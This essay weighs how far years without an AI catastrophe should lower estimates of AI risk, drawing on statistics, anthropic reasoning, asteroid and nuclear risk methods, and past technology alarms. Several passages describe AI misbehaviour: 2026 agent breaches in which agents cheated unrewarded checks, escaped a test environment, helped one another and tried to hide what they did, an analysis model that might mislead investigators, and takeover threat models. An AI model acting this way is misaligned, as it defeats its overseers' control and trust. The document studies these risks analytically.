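The simplest use of quiet years needs no theory of how AI develops. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost four years ago, and no event that everyone attributes to AI has crossed the legal threshold for a catastrophe since then. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe, p, is the same every year, and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of four quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)^4. By a common statistical convention, one rejects any value of p that would have made the observed record less than 5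 per cent likely. The highest value that survives this test satisfies

(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

Four years without a catastrophe therefore rule out a constant risk of more than about 53 per cent a year. This figure is an upper limit, not an estimate, because a risk of one in a million a year would make four such years even more likely.

A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the upper limit on p, the yearly probability of a catastrophe, at about 3/n after n years without one. It works when p is small, because the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is then close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After only four years p can still be large, which makes the shortcut inaccurate.

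| Quiet years | Exact 95 per cent limit on the yearly probability | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

For one year, the rule gives a figure above 100 per cent, which is impossible. For four years it gives 75 per cent, although with a yearly risk that high, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be only 0.4 per cent.

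The error comes from mistaking a hazard rate for a probability. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added up over time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) converts a total hazard of H into a probability of 1 − e^(−H). For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. After four quiet years, the rule of three gives a hazard of 0.75 a year, which the formula converts to the correct probability of 53 per cent.

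Long records can support much tighter limits. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, applies the same 5 per cent standard to vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical event that would destroy every planet in its neighbourhood. He infers from 13.7 billion years without one that such events are at least 4.5 billion years apart on average.

Nothing comparable is possible for AI. Hubinger's 10 per cent within ten years, if spread evenly, is just over 1 per cent a year, and rejecting it by this test would take about 284 years without a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a proposal for analysing the risks of frontier AI, calls reliance on observed history alone a naive baseline. Such a baseline leaves out catastrophes that have not happened, whether or not anyone has imagined them yet.

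### How far four quiet years should move a belief

An upper limit on the risk shows only which estimates are too high to be credible. Most people want to know how much to change their minds, which requires comparing the warning with a rival view. Suppose someone gives even odds to the views of a forecaster who issues the warning and a sceptic who puts the risk near zero. Under Bayes' rule, this person should multiply those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the forecaster and the sceptic gave to what then happened.

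A reader starts out thinking that a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to be right. Four years then pass without a catastrophe, as the sceptic was practically certain they would. If the forecaster gave a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly, the chance of four years without one was 0.9^(4/10), or about 96 per cent. The reader's belief in the forecast should therefore fall from 50 per cent to 0.96 / (0.96 + 1), which is 49 per cent. It should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or 9 per cent, if the forecaster had instead given a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe within the four years, because the chance of avoiding one was then only 10 per cent.

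| Forecast | Chance it gave to four quiet years | Belief in it afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 96% | 49% |
| 50% within ten years | 76% | 43% |
| 90% within four years | 10% | 9% |

Even a full decade without a catastrophe would only lower the first forecast to 47 per cent. This doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is evading the test. Someone who gives disaster a 10 per cent chance thinks, like the sceptic, that it probably won't happen, so their predictions hardly differ until it does.

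How confident a person remains also depends on how confident they were at the start. Someone who began 90 per cent confident in the third forecast would still be 47 per cent confident in it after the four years.

These figures assume that the danger is the same every year. Most people who warn about AI think it is growing. If so, the early years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the hazard of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady economic growth adds about the same amount to the hazard each year. If the hazard started at zero and rose this way for ten years, only 16 per cent of the total would fall in the first four. Belief in the middle forecast would then drop to 47 per cent instead of 43.

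The quiet years are therefore strong evidence against anyone who was highly confident of a catastrophe before now, but very weak evidence against a modest probability, or a high one that applies mostly to later years. None of the warnings of September 2026 has reached its date, and Amodei's will be the first, by September 2027. Someone who now thinks his warning has a 50 per cent chance of being right should lower that to 9 per cent after a quiet year if Amodei meant a 90 per cent chance, but only to 47 per cent if he meant 10 per cent. Without a figure from him, nobody will be able to say how much a quiet year counts against him. He could also reply that companies had improved their safeguards in time.

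### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, as they can on a smaller catastrophe, so every observer's past is free of it, however dangerous their world may be. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the risk of the very worst events.

Ćirković and colleagues used a supervolcano as an example. Suppose that a huge eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a certain period, and that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption, and people survive on 50 of the 500 that do. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took one in eleven for the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance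 of survival approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history gives no reliable estimate of the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

Tegmark and Bostrom had already made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). To avoid the distortion that comes from our having survived, they used the age of the Earth as evidence. If cosmic catastrophes were very frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen much earlier than ours did, before a catastrophe could prevent them.

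Thomas accepts the volcano calculation but thinks it answers the wrong question. It starts with the true chance of an eruption and gives the number of eruptions survivors should expect to find. But people know how many eruptions there have been and want to know the chance. They also know that life has lasted a long time, which the calculation leaves out. This is evidence that eruptions are rare, because long survival is much more likely if they are.

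Suppose the example now runs for eleven periods, with a million dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption in each period is one half, and a million calm ones, where it is one in eleven. On both kinds, nine eruptions in ten kill everyone. After eleven periods, about 1,400 dangerous planets and 391,000 calm ones still have inhabitants. Among the surviving dangerous planets, the most common record is exactly one past eruption, as the theory of the shadow implies, and about 540 have it. But about 38,600 calm planets have the same record. Inhabitants who find exactly one eruption in their past are therefore about 72 times as likely to be on a calm planet as on a dangerous one, and on a calm planet the frequency they observe matches the true chance.

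Thomas reaches the same conclusion by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from safety. She would have survived to discover an eruption that wiped out humanity, so she can estimate the risk from the record in the ordinary way. A person on Earth could not have lived to see a record of such an eruption, but he knows the same facts about eruptions as she does and should arrive at the same estimate. Thomas acknowledges that his analysis depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances.

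The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes the point with Russian roulette. A player who picks one of two guns at random and survives has reason to think it was the safer gun, even though a dead player could not have concluded anything. If one gun has one of its six chambers loaded and the other has five, the survivor should be 83 per cent confident of having picked the first.

This dispute is irrelevant to most catastrophic AI risk, because an event just past the legal threshold would leave plenty of people to record it. It matters only for warnings of extinction, where Thomas has the stronger argument. If people could learn nothing from their survival, a forecast of 90 per cent extinction within four years would be just as credible after those years as before, and no such forecast could ever fail. The dispute makes almost no difference to a forecast like Hubinger's, because after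 four years of survival, someone who had given it even odds of being right would lower those odds by one percentage point if Thomas is right and leave them unchanged if he is wrong.

### Why the next model may differ from the last

A more serious problem for the argument from absence is that AI changes from year to year. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits Bostrom with distinguishing the danger of being in a situation from the danger of moving to a new one. An asteroid strike is a danger of the first kind, since its probability grows with the time people are exposed to it. The entry suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example of the second.

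Gan applies the distinction to AI development. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on the size of the advance, not its speed. Pausing development therefore stops the step hazard during the pause, but the state hazard of existing models continues.

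The dam from earlier becomes a closer comparison if the council fills the reservoir in stages. At any given water level, the dam has some chance of bursting each month, which is the state hazard. Each rise also puts the wall under a load it has never carried, which is the step hazard. Five safe years with the reservoir half full are good evidence about the risk at that level but poor evidence about the risk when it is full.

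For step hazard, then, the relevant count is the number of advances, not years. If the past four years contained ten advances of similar size and danger, the 95 per cent limit would be 26 per cent per advance, the same figure as for ten quiet years in the table. State hazard has a different problem, because each new model starts with no record. After a model's first quiet month in use, the limit on its monthly chance of catastrophe is still 95 per cent without evidence from its predecessors.

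Past models may have been harmless because they behaved as their developers intended, or because they could do little damage when they did not. Gan assumes that a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. If weakness has kept people safe, that protection will disappear as models improve. Until it does, the record would be the same as if models had behaved as intended, so four years without a catastrophe do not show which explanation is right.

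Humanity's long survival can't show that the risk from superintelligence is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), whose work Thomas discusses, found that humans would be about a million times more likely to have survived their 200,000 years if the yearly risk of extinction were one in 100 million than if it were one in 14,000. But they were estimating natural risks such as asteroid impacts, which people have faced throughout that time, and nobody in that time lived alongside a superintelligence.

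A warning about future systems can still be testable. Gan's calculations use a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. That is far worse than the legal threshold. The danger period begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering, and lasts about 18 months. Years without a catastrophe before that milestone are not evidence against the forecast. But if 18 months of full-speed development followed it without a catastrophe, someone who had put the chance that the forecast was right at 50 per cent would lower it to 20 per cent. This partly answers Vermeer's complaint that such forecasts are prophecies, since it specifies when the absence of a catastrophe would start to count as evidence.

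### The reply from continuity

People who find the past reassuring can object that the dam comparison exaggerates how much one model differs from the next. Developers build each model with methods and data similar to those behind the previous one. El Louadi points out that performance has followed predictable curves while computing power and data grew by more than six orders of magnitude, without the sudden change that an intelligence explosion would require. If the next model is only slightly stronger than the last, it will probably be only slightly more dangerous, and the last model's safety is good evidence about the next one's.

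People who worry about AI also rely on continuity between current and future systems. In Gan's model, what researchers learn about the safety of one system reduces the hazard of every later one. If nothing carried over, safety research on today's models would do little to protect people from future ones, and pausing to do more of it would be much less useful.

Smooth progress on one measure, however, can produce a sudden change on another. Suppose an AI must complete 50 steps in a row to break out of a secure system, and a single error would get it caught. At 90 per cent reliability per step, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. At 95 per cent, it succeeds 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 61 per cent of the time. Steady gains in reliability would therefore produce almost no escapes at first and then a great many. El Louadi's curves measure how well models predict text, which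 is closer to the reliability of a step than to the number of escapes. Continuity is thus a better guide to the next model than to one several generations away, and it offers less reassurance over a ten-year forecast.

If the behaviour of one generation of models is a guide to the next, the breaches of 2026 are a reason for concern, just as the uneventful record of 2023 to 2025 is a reason for calm. A critic who is reassured by the earlier record but not concerned by the breaches needs to explain why small failures of control would not lead to larger ones.

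## Estimating unseen disasters from small events and from theory

People in other fields have also had to estimate the chance of disasters that nobody has seen, working from smaller events of the same kind, from a theory of how the disaster would happen, or from both. The best example is asteroid impact. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review requested by the US Congress, found no significant loss of life from impacts in historical times but estimated a long-term average of 91 deaths a year.

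### How asteroids acquired a baseline

Small impacts happen often enough for people to observe them. In 2013 an object about 20 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia, and the shock wave injured more than 1,500 people, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). A larger explosion over Tunguska in Siberia flattened more than 2,000 square kilometres of forest in 1908.

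For the largest impacts, astronomers don't have to extrapolate from events like these, because they can count the asteroids that might one day hit. Telescopes miss some, so astronomers estimate the total partly from how often they rediscover objects they already knew about. They then multiply the total by the chance that any one object strikes the Earth. The National Research Council reported about 940 near-Earth objects wider than 1 kilometre, each with an average chance of about 1.6 in a billion per year:

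940 × 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

That is one impact about every 665,000 years, which the review rounds to 700,000. It gives intervals for other sizes too.

| Diameter of object | Scale of damage | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Explosion in the air | 200 years |
| 50 m | Local | 2,000 years |
| 140 m | Regional | 30,000 years |
| 1 km | Possibly global | 700,000 years |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years |

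Other researchers can check such figures with a different method. Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, simulated the orbits of five million objects over 150 years and found that three hit the Earth. Applied to an estimated 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres, this gives one impact about every 11,000 years, compared with the review's 30,000. With only three hits, one more or fewer would change the estimated rate by a third. The published estimates they collected for this size range from about 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 10,000. These differ by a factor of 50, but they are all inconsistent with expecting such an impact every decade or thinking it practically impossible.

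Researchers estimated deaths by simulating objects of each size landing at random on a map of the world's population. Three-quarters of the simulated impacts killed nobody, because they hit oceans or empty land. For each size, the researchers multiplied the deaths per impact by the frequency of impacts, then added up the results. This gave more than 1,000 expected deaths a year before NASA began a systematic search for the largest objects. By 2010 the search had found nearly 85 per cent of those wider than 1 kilometre, and none of the ones it found had a significant chance of hitting the Earth within a century. Knowing this reduced the estimate to 91 deaths a year, although NASA had not moved any asteroids.

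The figure of 91 deaths depends on how big an object must be to cause a global catastrophe, which the calculation assumed was 1.5 kilometres. *Minority Opinion* (Boslough, 2010), a dissent by a member of one of the review's panels, argued that the best estimate was 3 kilometres and that astronomers had already found every asteroid of that size. About half of the 91 deaths came from objects above the assumed threshold, so on Boslough's view the figure should be nearer 45.

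The review compared its estimate of 91 expected deaths a year with 3 to 7 from sharks, 36,000 from earthquakes and 1.2 million from traffic. The United States was then spending about $4 million a year on the search, and the National Research Council described what larger annual budgets would buy. With $10 million, NASA could continue its existing surveys but would never complete the search Congress had ordered for objects down to 140 metres across. With $50 million, it could probably finish by 2030. With $250 million, it could add a backup survey and test a way of deflecting an asteroid in space. Even the largest budget comes to only $2.7 million per expected death, on the generous assumption that it would prevent all 91.

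The committee compared this spending to an insurance premium and left the amount to politicians. According to The Planetary Society's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, Congress ordered the wider search in 2005 without specifying any funding, and the budget stayed below $4 million a year for five years. It then grew more than fortyfold within a decade, although the asteroids had not become more dangerous. With an agreed estimate of expected deaths, people can work out what each budget would achieve, but they still have to decide how much to spend.

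Small impacts are a poor guide to frequency even in this favourable case. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors*, a study of objects about 10 metres wide, notes that estimates of how often they hit range from once every 2–3 years to once every 20–40 years. Cheng and Scolnic (2026), in *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II*, compared four records of explosions in the Earth's atmosphere with a model of the asteroid population. The records implied between 2.2 and 21 times as many impacts as the model. The disagreement matters little for objects a kilometre wide, because astronomers have counted most of those directly. But an error of that size would carry through to the final estimate for a hazard whose causes nobody can count.

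### Why past losses can understate the expected loss

Most of the expected deaths from asteroids come from impacts that no human has ever recorded. Something similar happens with any hazard that has a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare but still common enough to account for much of the average. The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least S is

Pr(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ

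where C is a constant and a smaller μ means a heavier tail.

Suppose that accidents in some industry cost $1 million, $10 million, $100 million, and so on up to $100 billion. With each tenfold increase in cost, accidents of at least that size become five times rarer, which corresponds to a μ of about 0.7. In the long run, 3,125 accidents would break down as follows.

| Cost of accident | Number of accidents | Combined cost |
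|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2,500 | $2.5 billion |
| $10 million | 500 | $5 billion |
| $100 million | 100 | $10 billion |
| $1 billion | 20 | $20 billion |
| $10 billion | 4 | $40 billion |
| $100 billion | 1 | $100 billion |

The total is $177.5 billion, so the expected loss is $56.8 million per accident. An insurer with records of only 25 accidents would typically have twenty that cost $1 million, four that cost $10 million and one that cost $100 million. These average $6.4 million, about one-ninth of the expected loss. The insurer's records are accurate, and it has no particular reason to suspect that the average is too low, because 82 per cent of sets of 25 accidents include none costing $1 billion or more.

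If the next accident then costs $100 billion, the average rises to about $3.9 billion, 68 times too high. People who rely on the average of past losses are therefore likely to be complacent before a disaster and to overreact after one.

The expected loss also depends on the largest accident that could happen, which the insurer has almost certainly never seen. If the maximum were $1 trillion instead of $100 billion, with the same pattern of frequencies, the expected loss would double to about $114 million. With no maximum, the expected loss would be infinite, as it is for every power law with μ of 1 or less.

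The effect appears in data on wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimated the average number of deaths per conflict from the shape of the whole distribution, and found that it could be almost three times the average in the historical record. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) adds that people can mistake the long gaps between the largest wars for a decline in violence, which the data do not show.

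AI harm may or may not follow this pattern. If it does, even complete and accurate incident databases could show far less than the expected loss. But this does not support any particular warning, because the past average would also be low if the danger really were low. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the tail (the rare, very large losses), either from a long record or from an understanding of how small accidents turn into large ones.

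### Two tests from industry

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody for every major injury at work. Safety managers still call this ratio the accident triangle. Many managers concluded that fewer minor injuries would mean fewer disasters, which is true only if both have the same causes.

Estimating disasters from small events can fail when the two have different causes, as it did before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 workers. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken declining rates of personal injury for a sign that its refineries were handling dangerous materials safely. Those rates were a reasonable measure of how well BP protected workers from accidents with ladders and tools, but a poor predictor of explosions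 like this one, which began when operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid.

Nuclear engineers use a more ambitious method. They model everything that could fail in a reactor, estimate the chance of each failure, and calculate how often a combination of failures would damage the core. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) compared the calculated rates with the actual record. For light water reactors, the most common type, the highest calculated rate in general use was one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At that rate, the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years the world had accumulated would be expected to produce roughly one case of core damage. There had been between three and five, depending on whether one counts the three reactors damaged at Fukushima in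 2011 separately.

This could be bad luck. If the calculated rate were right, the chance of three or more events would have been between 8 and 19 per cent. The result for large releases of radioactivity looks worse. Their calculated rate was ten times lower, which made the chance of two or more about 1 per cent at most, yet both Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima caused large releases. If Chernobyl is excluded because it was not a light water reactor, only Fukushima remains, and the chance of at least one large release was about 10 to 14 per cent. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions.

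Sornette and colleagues therefore turned to a larger set of 99 nuclear events that had killed someone or cost more than $50,000. The losses followed a power law with a μ of about 0.7, the same as in the worked example, and accidents costing more than $1 billion were about a hundred times as frequent as the standard calculations from the 1970s implied. To explain this, they propose a simple cascade model, in which each failure has some chance of causing another that multiplies the damage. The model gives a μ of about 0.7 if every barrier in a plant has a one-in-five chance of failing and every failure makes the accident ten times as costly. Engineers who overlook some of the ways one failure can cause another will underestimate the largest accidents most.

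After Chernobyl, the rate of nuclear incidents fell by about 70 per cent, but the proportion of large losses to small ones did not change noticeably. Operators had become better at preventing accidents but apparently not at limiting the damage once one began. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) found that the Fukushima accident of March 2011 accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the damage from 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. Before Fukushima, the falling number of accidents would have given false reassurance about the risk of a very large one.

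Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that scores near misses. Analysts enter the actual failures into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining protections would have failed too. In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The programme put the chance of core damage from this and related problems at about 6 in 1,000, far above the one in a million at which it normally counts an event as a precursor to an accident.

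These scores can be added up. If a country's near misses had scores totalling 0.01 in an average year, that would suggest about one damaged core per century, even if no core had ever been damaged. Unlike Heinrich's ratio, this method gives much more weight to an event that left only one barrier standing than to a trivial mishap. But the scores come from the same kind of model as the calculated rates, so both omit any chain of failures that the engineers never thought of.

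### Colliders and the chance of a mistake

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had no record of accidents when it started up in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that the Earth had already survived similar collisions from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that strike the atmosphere with at least as much energy. Over the Earth's history, cosmic rays had produced about as many collisions as 100,000 complete runs of the collider's programme.

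This argument had a gap, because anything created by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Earth, while a black hole made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists answered by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even such fast-moving objects. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars for a very long time, and astronomers can still see the stars. Since people could have observed the destruction of a distant star, this evidence also avoids the dispute about what survivors can learn from their own survival.

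*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicists never published a probability of disaster, though one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at a conference of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should simply adopt a number that small. A scientific report gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

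P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and about a thousand times the report's estimate.

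One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get the dose wrong for about 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they administer, even though patients' lives depend on getting it right. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

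For most estimates, an error could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. A separate argument for the same conclusion helps, because two independent arguments are less likely to fail together. The argument from dense stars helps with the collider for this reason, though it is not wholly independent of the first argument, since both rely on what physicists know about cosmic rays.

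Their formula also applies to AI, where the chance of a flawed argument is much greater than one in a thousand. Suppose a critic is 90 per cent sure of an argument that AI cannot cause extinction within ten years. If the critic would put the risk at 10 per cent should the argument fail, the overall risk is 1 per cent rather than zero. Doubt lowers the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of disaster. A person who is 80 per cent sure of an argument for a 99 per cent risk, and would otherwise say 10 per cent, should put the risk at about 81 per cent. For a middling figure such as Hubinger's, allowing for error could raise or lower the estimate, and the formula alone does not determine which.

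### What AI has instead

The online essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats asteroids as an exception among existential risks. Astronomers can estimate the danger because they have thousands of observed impacts and a physical theory that connects an object's size with its energy. The essay argues that forecasters of AI risk have neither, since the main uncertainties are about technical progress and how people will govern AI.

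Some forecasters have tried to use theory to estimate when AI will match human abilities, assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. The essay points out that this assumption is far weaker than anything in the asteroid calculation and would not show whether people could control such a system.

The RAND study of routes to extinction, the work behind Vermeer's objection, used physical limits instead. According to Breakthrough Journal, whose writers are sceptical of extinction forecasts, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are not enough usable warheads to kill everyone. But RAND thought it plausible that an AI could cause extinction by deliberately heating the climate, because it might secretly manufacture powerful greenhouse gases on a huge scale. The writers ask why an AI able to take over so much industry could not also build more warheads. The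 number of warheads is a firm limit only if we know what the AI can do, which is in dispute.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to demands for better probabilities with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had advised against the launch. Like people assessing AI risk, those engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that AI differs from such cases only in degree, and that people who can't avoid a decision have to use imprecise and contested judgements because nothing better exists.

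That is a good reason not to ignore a warning merely because it lacks a precise probability. But the engineers had stronger evidence than the comparison suggests. They had found damage to the rubber seals of boosters recovered from earlier flights, and a seal of the same kind failed on *Challenger*. The earlier damage was a precursor because it showed the same part beginning to fail in the same way. Any comparable evidence about AI would have to come from incidents such as the agent breaches of 2026.

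### Whether the breaches are precursors

Ajeya Cotra said that the Hugging Face breach was more than halfway to a full AI takeover, which is in effect an informal near-miss score. She was thinking of a takeover in which agents first gain control of the AI company itself. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes her as saying that the incident was far more severe than she had expected, both in what the agents did and in why they did it. The agents often tried to help one another or make the whole group more capable, even when this did nothing for their own tasks.

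Agents that get halfway to a takeover don't necessarily have a 50 per cent chance of completing it. Suppose a takeover would require agents to get past ten obstacles, and they got past five. With a 90 per cent chance of overcoming each of the rest, they would complete the takeover 59 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance at each, they would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. A nuclear analyst could use a model of the plant to tell which case applied. Cotra has no such model, and she describes her estimate with the word "feels".

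Breakthrough Journal attributes the same events to failures of training and security. On its account, the agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a test environment with the security gaps Melanie Mitchell pointed out. According to the journal, every prominent incident of this kind has happened during training or testing. It compares such tests to flights in which engineers push a prototype aircraft to its limits to find out when it will fail.

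The comparison with test flights is less reassuring than it sounds, because an engineer whose prototype loses a wing under extreme stress has still learned something about the wing and has to find the cause before building the next one. The absence of clear trouble in released products doesn't answer Cotra's argument either, because she describes a route through the company, where developers work with unreleased models and sometimes turn the safeguards off.

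Breakthrough Journal makes a stronger argument about the cause. If the agents behaved as they did because of particular rewards and a badly built test environment, developers may be able to correct both, and the breach would then be weak evidence about later systems. But poor security and dangerous behaviour can both explain the breach, since a weak barrier let the agents out and their training led them to try. The breach is a precursor of a takeover only if the behaviour persists in more capable systems after companies have repaired the barrier.

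Experience in other industries suggests that the small event should also involve the same mechanism as the disaster, as the damaged seals did and the cuts and falls at Texas City did not. The main motive that METR found was an interest in how a test is scored, and one of the main points in dispute is whether that could lead to an attempt to seize a company. The Nation reports that some people who doubt a takeover concluded instead that criminals could direct a similar swarm against government websites or water filtration plants. The breach is a better precursor of that disaster, because the agents showed that they could break in and a human attacker would supply the motive.

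Analysts would also need to list the barriers between a breach and the disaster and estimate how likely each is to fail. They should do this before the next incident, so that nobody can choose the barriers to fit a conclusion. To turn the scores into a rate, they would need a measure of exposure, which the incident databases lack. In this case, that measure is the number of similar tests, including those that ended without a breach.

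They would also need reliable records, which may become harder to get. Platformer reports that the agents' attempts to hide what had happened mostly failed, but that later agents might succeed. The METR investigators used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. They said they could not rule out that it had misled them, whereas inspectors examining a corroded nuclear reactor have no comparable worry about their instruments.

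The two readings lead to different predictions. If the trouble lay in a few bad rewards and a weak test environment, serious breaches should become rare once companies have corrected them, even as models grow more capable. If Cotra is right, stronger agents should keep finding ways past better barriers, and get further each time. Companies could help test these predictions by publishing every breach, the number of comparable runs, the barriers in place, and how many of them the agents overcame.

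## Past technology alarms as a base rate

People have predicted technological disaster many times, and civilisation has survived. Sceptics put warnings about AI in the same reference class as these earlier alarms. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. If most alarms in the class were false, the base rate of true ones is low, and people should initially doubt a new one.

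### The argument from earlier alarms

*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium magazine, argues that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply." It lists earlier predictions: nuclear war would kill everyone, pollution and the exhaustion of resources would leave a wasteland, overpopulation would bring mass starvation, and global warming would make the planet too hot for human life. Now many people fear AI.

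The Palladium essay is mainly about how such beliefs spread. It traces the first popular one to the years after the First World War, when writers across the West argued that increasingly powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. But explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false, and the essay acknowledges that readers should judge the reasoning behind each prediction separately.

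Writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers disputing the environmental movement's claims that technology leads to catastrophe, draw a more modest lesson from similar history. They conclude that one should examine the supposed path to disaster and the mathematics behind it, and that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit. This is a reason to check the steps in a warning about AI, regardless of how many earlier warnings failed.

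Palladium's list would be weak evidence even if every alarm on it had been false. The interwar fear and the four later ones make five alarms without a collapse. By the calculation used earlier for quiet years, the chance that an alarm of this kind comes true could still be as high as 45 per cent. Two of the five could also still come true. Nuclear weapons still exist, and the warning was about what would happen if countries used them on a large scale. Global warming is still under way.

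The interwar writers were also more accurate than the list suggests. Palladium credits some of them with predicting the indiscriminate bombing of cities. The Second World War then killed more than 50 million people, a million times the 50 deaths that some AI laws use as the threshold for a catastrophe. Civilisation survived, so the prediction of collapse was wrong, but anyone who dismissed the whole warning in 1930 would have been badly wrong too. The list is therefore relevant to Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings of extinction, but hardly relevant to warnings of smaller disasters.

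### The alarms left off the list

In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, criticised a version of the argument which holds that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. He answered that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that the coffee example gives no reason to group AI with the false alarms rather than with those. People have also worried too little about real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who uses past panics as a rule of thumb should first show that needless panic is more common than neglect. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this, and that it may be impossible.

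He found the same fault in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who is worried about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible, but not that superintelligence is possible.

How examples of false alarms were chosen matters more than how many there are. Suppose 60 per cent of past alarms were false in one possible history and 10 per cent in another. Five alarms picked at random would all be false about 8 per cent of the time in the first history and once in 100,000 times in the second, so finding that all five were false would be very strong evidence for the first. But an essayist who looks for five false alarms will find them in either history, so the list is no evidence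 for one over the other.

Alexander's comparison needs a correction, though. The base rate should measure how often warnings prove right, so it should exclude disasters that nobody warned about. Tobacco belongs in the count because doctors warned about it for years. Alexander had also said that prophecies of mass death sometimes come true, citing the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten described a sceptic who would object that nobody predicted these far enough ahead for them to count as long-term forecasts. That seems fair for the Black Death and AIDS, but less so for the war, since Palladium describes a decade in which many people expected one.

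### Trains, electricity and the end of the world

The venture capitalist Sarah Guo told a New York Times conference that people had at some point considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. If she is right, the class of false alarms is much larger and includes alarms about technologies that nobody fears now.

Victorian doctors speculated in medical journals that the motion of trains could injure the brain, and the press reported on "railway madmen" who might attack other passengers. In New York, fatal accidents with overhead electric wires led to public outrage and demands that companies bury the wires. The fear about trains was mistaken, unlike the fear about wires, but both were about harm to individuals.

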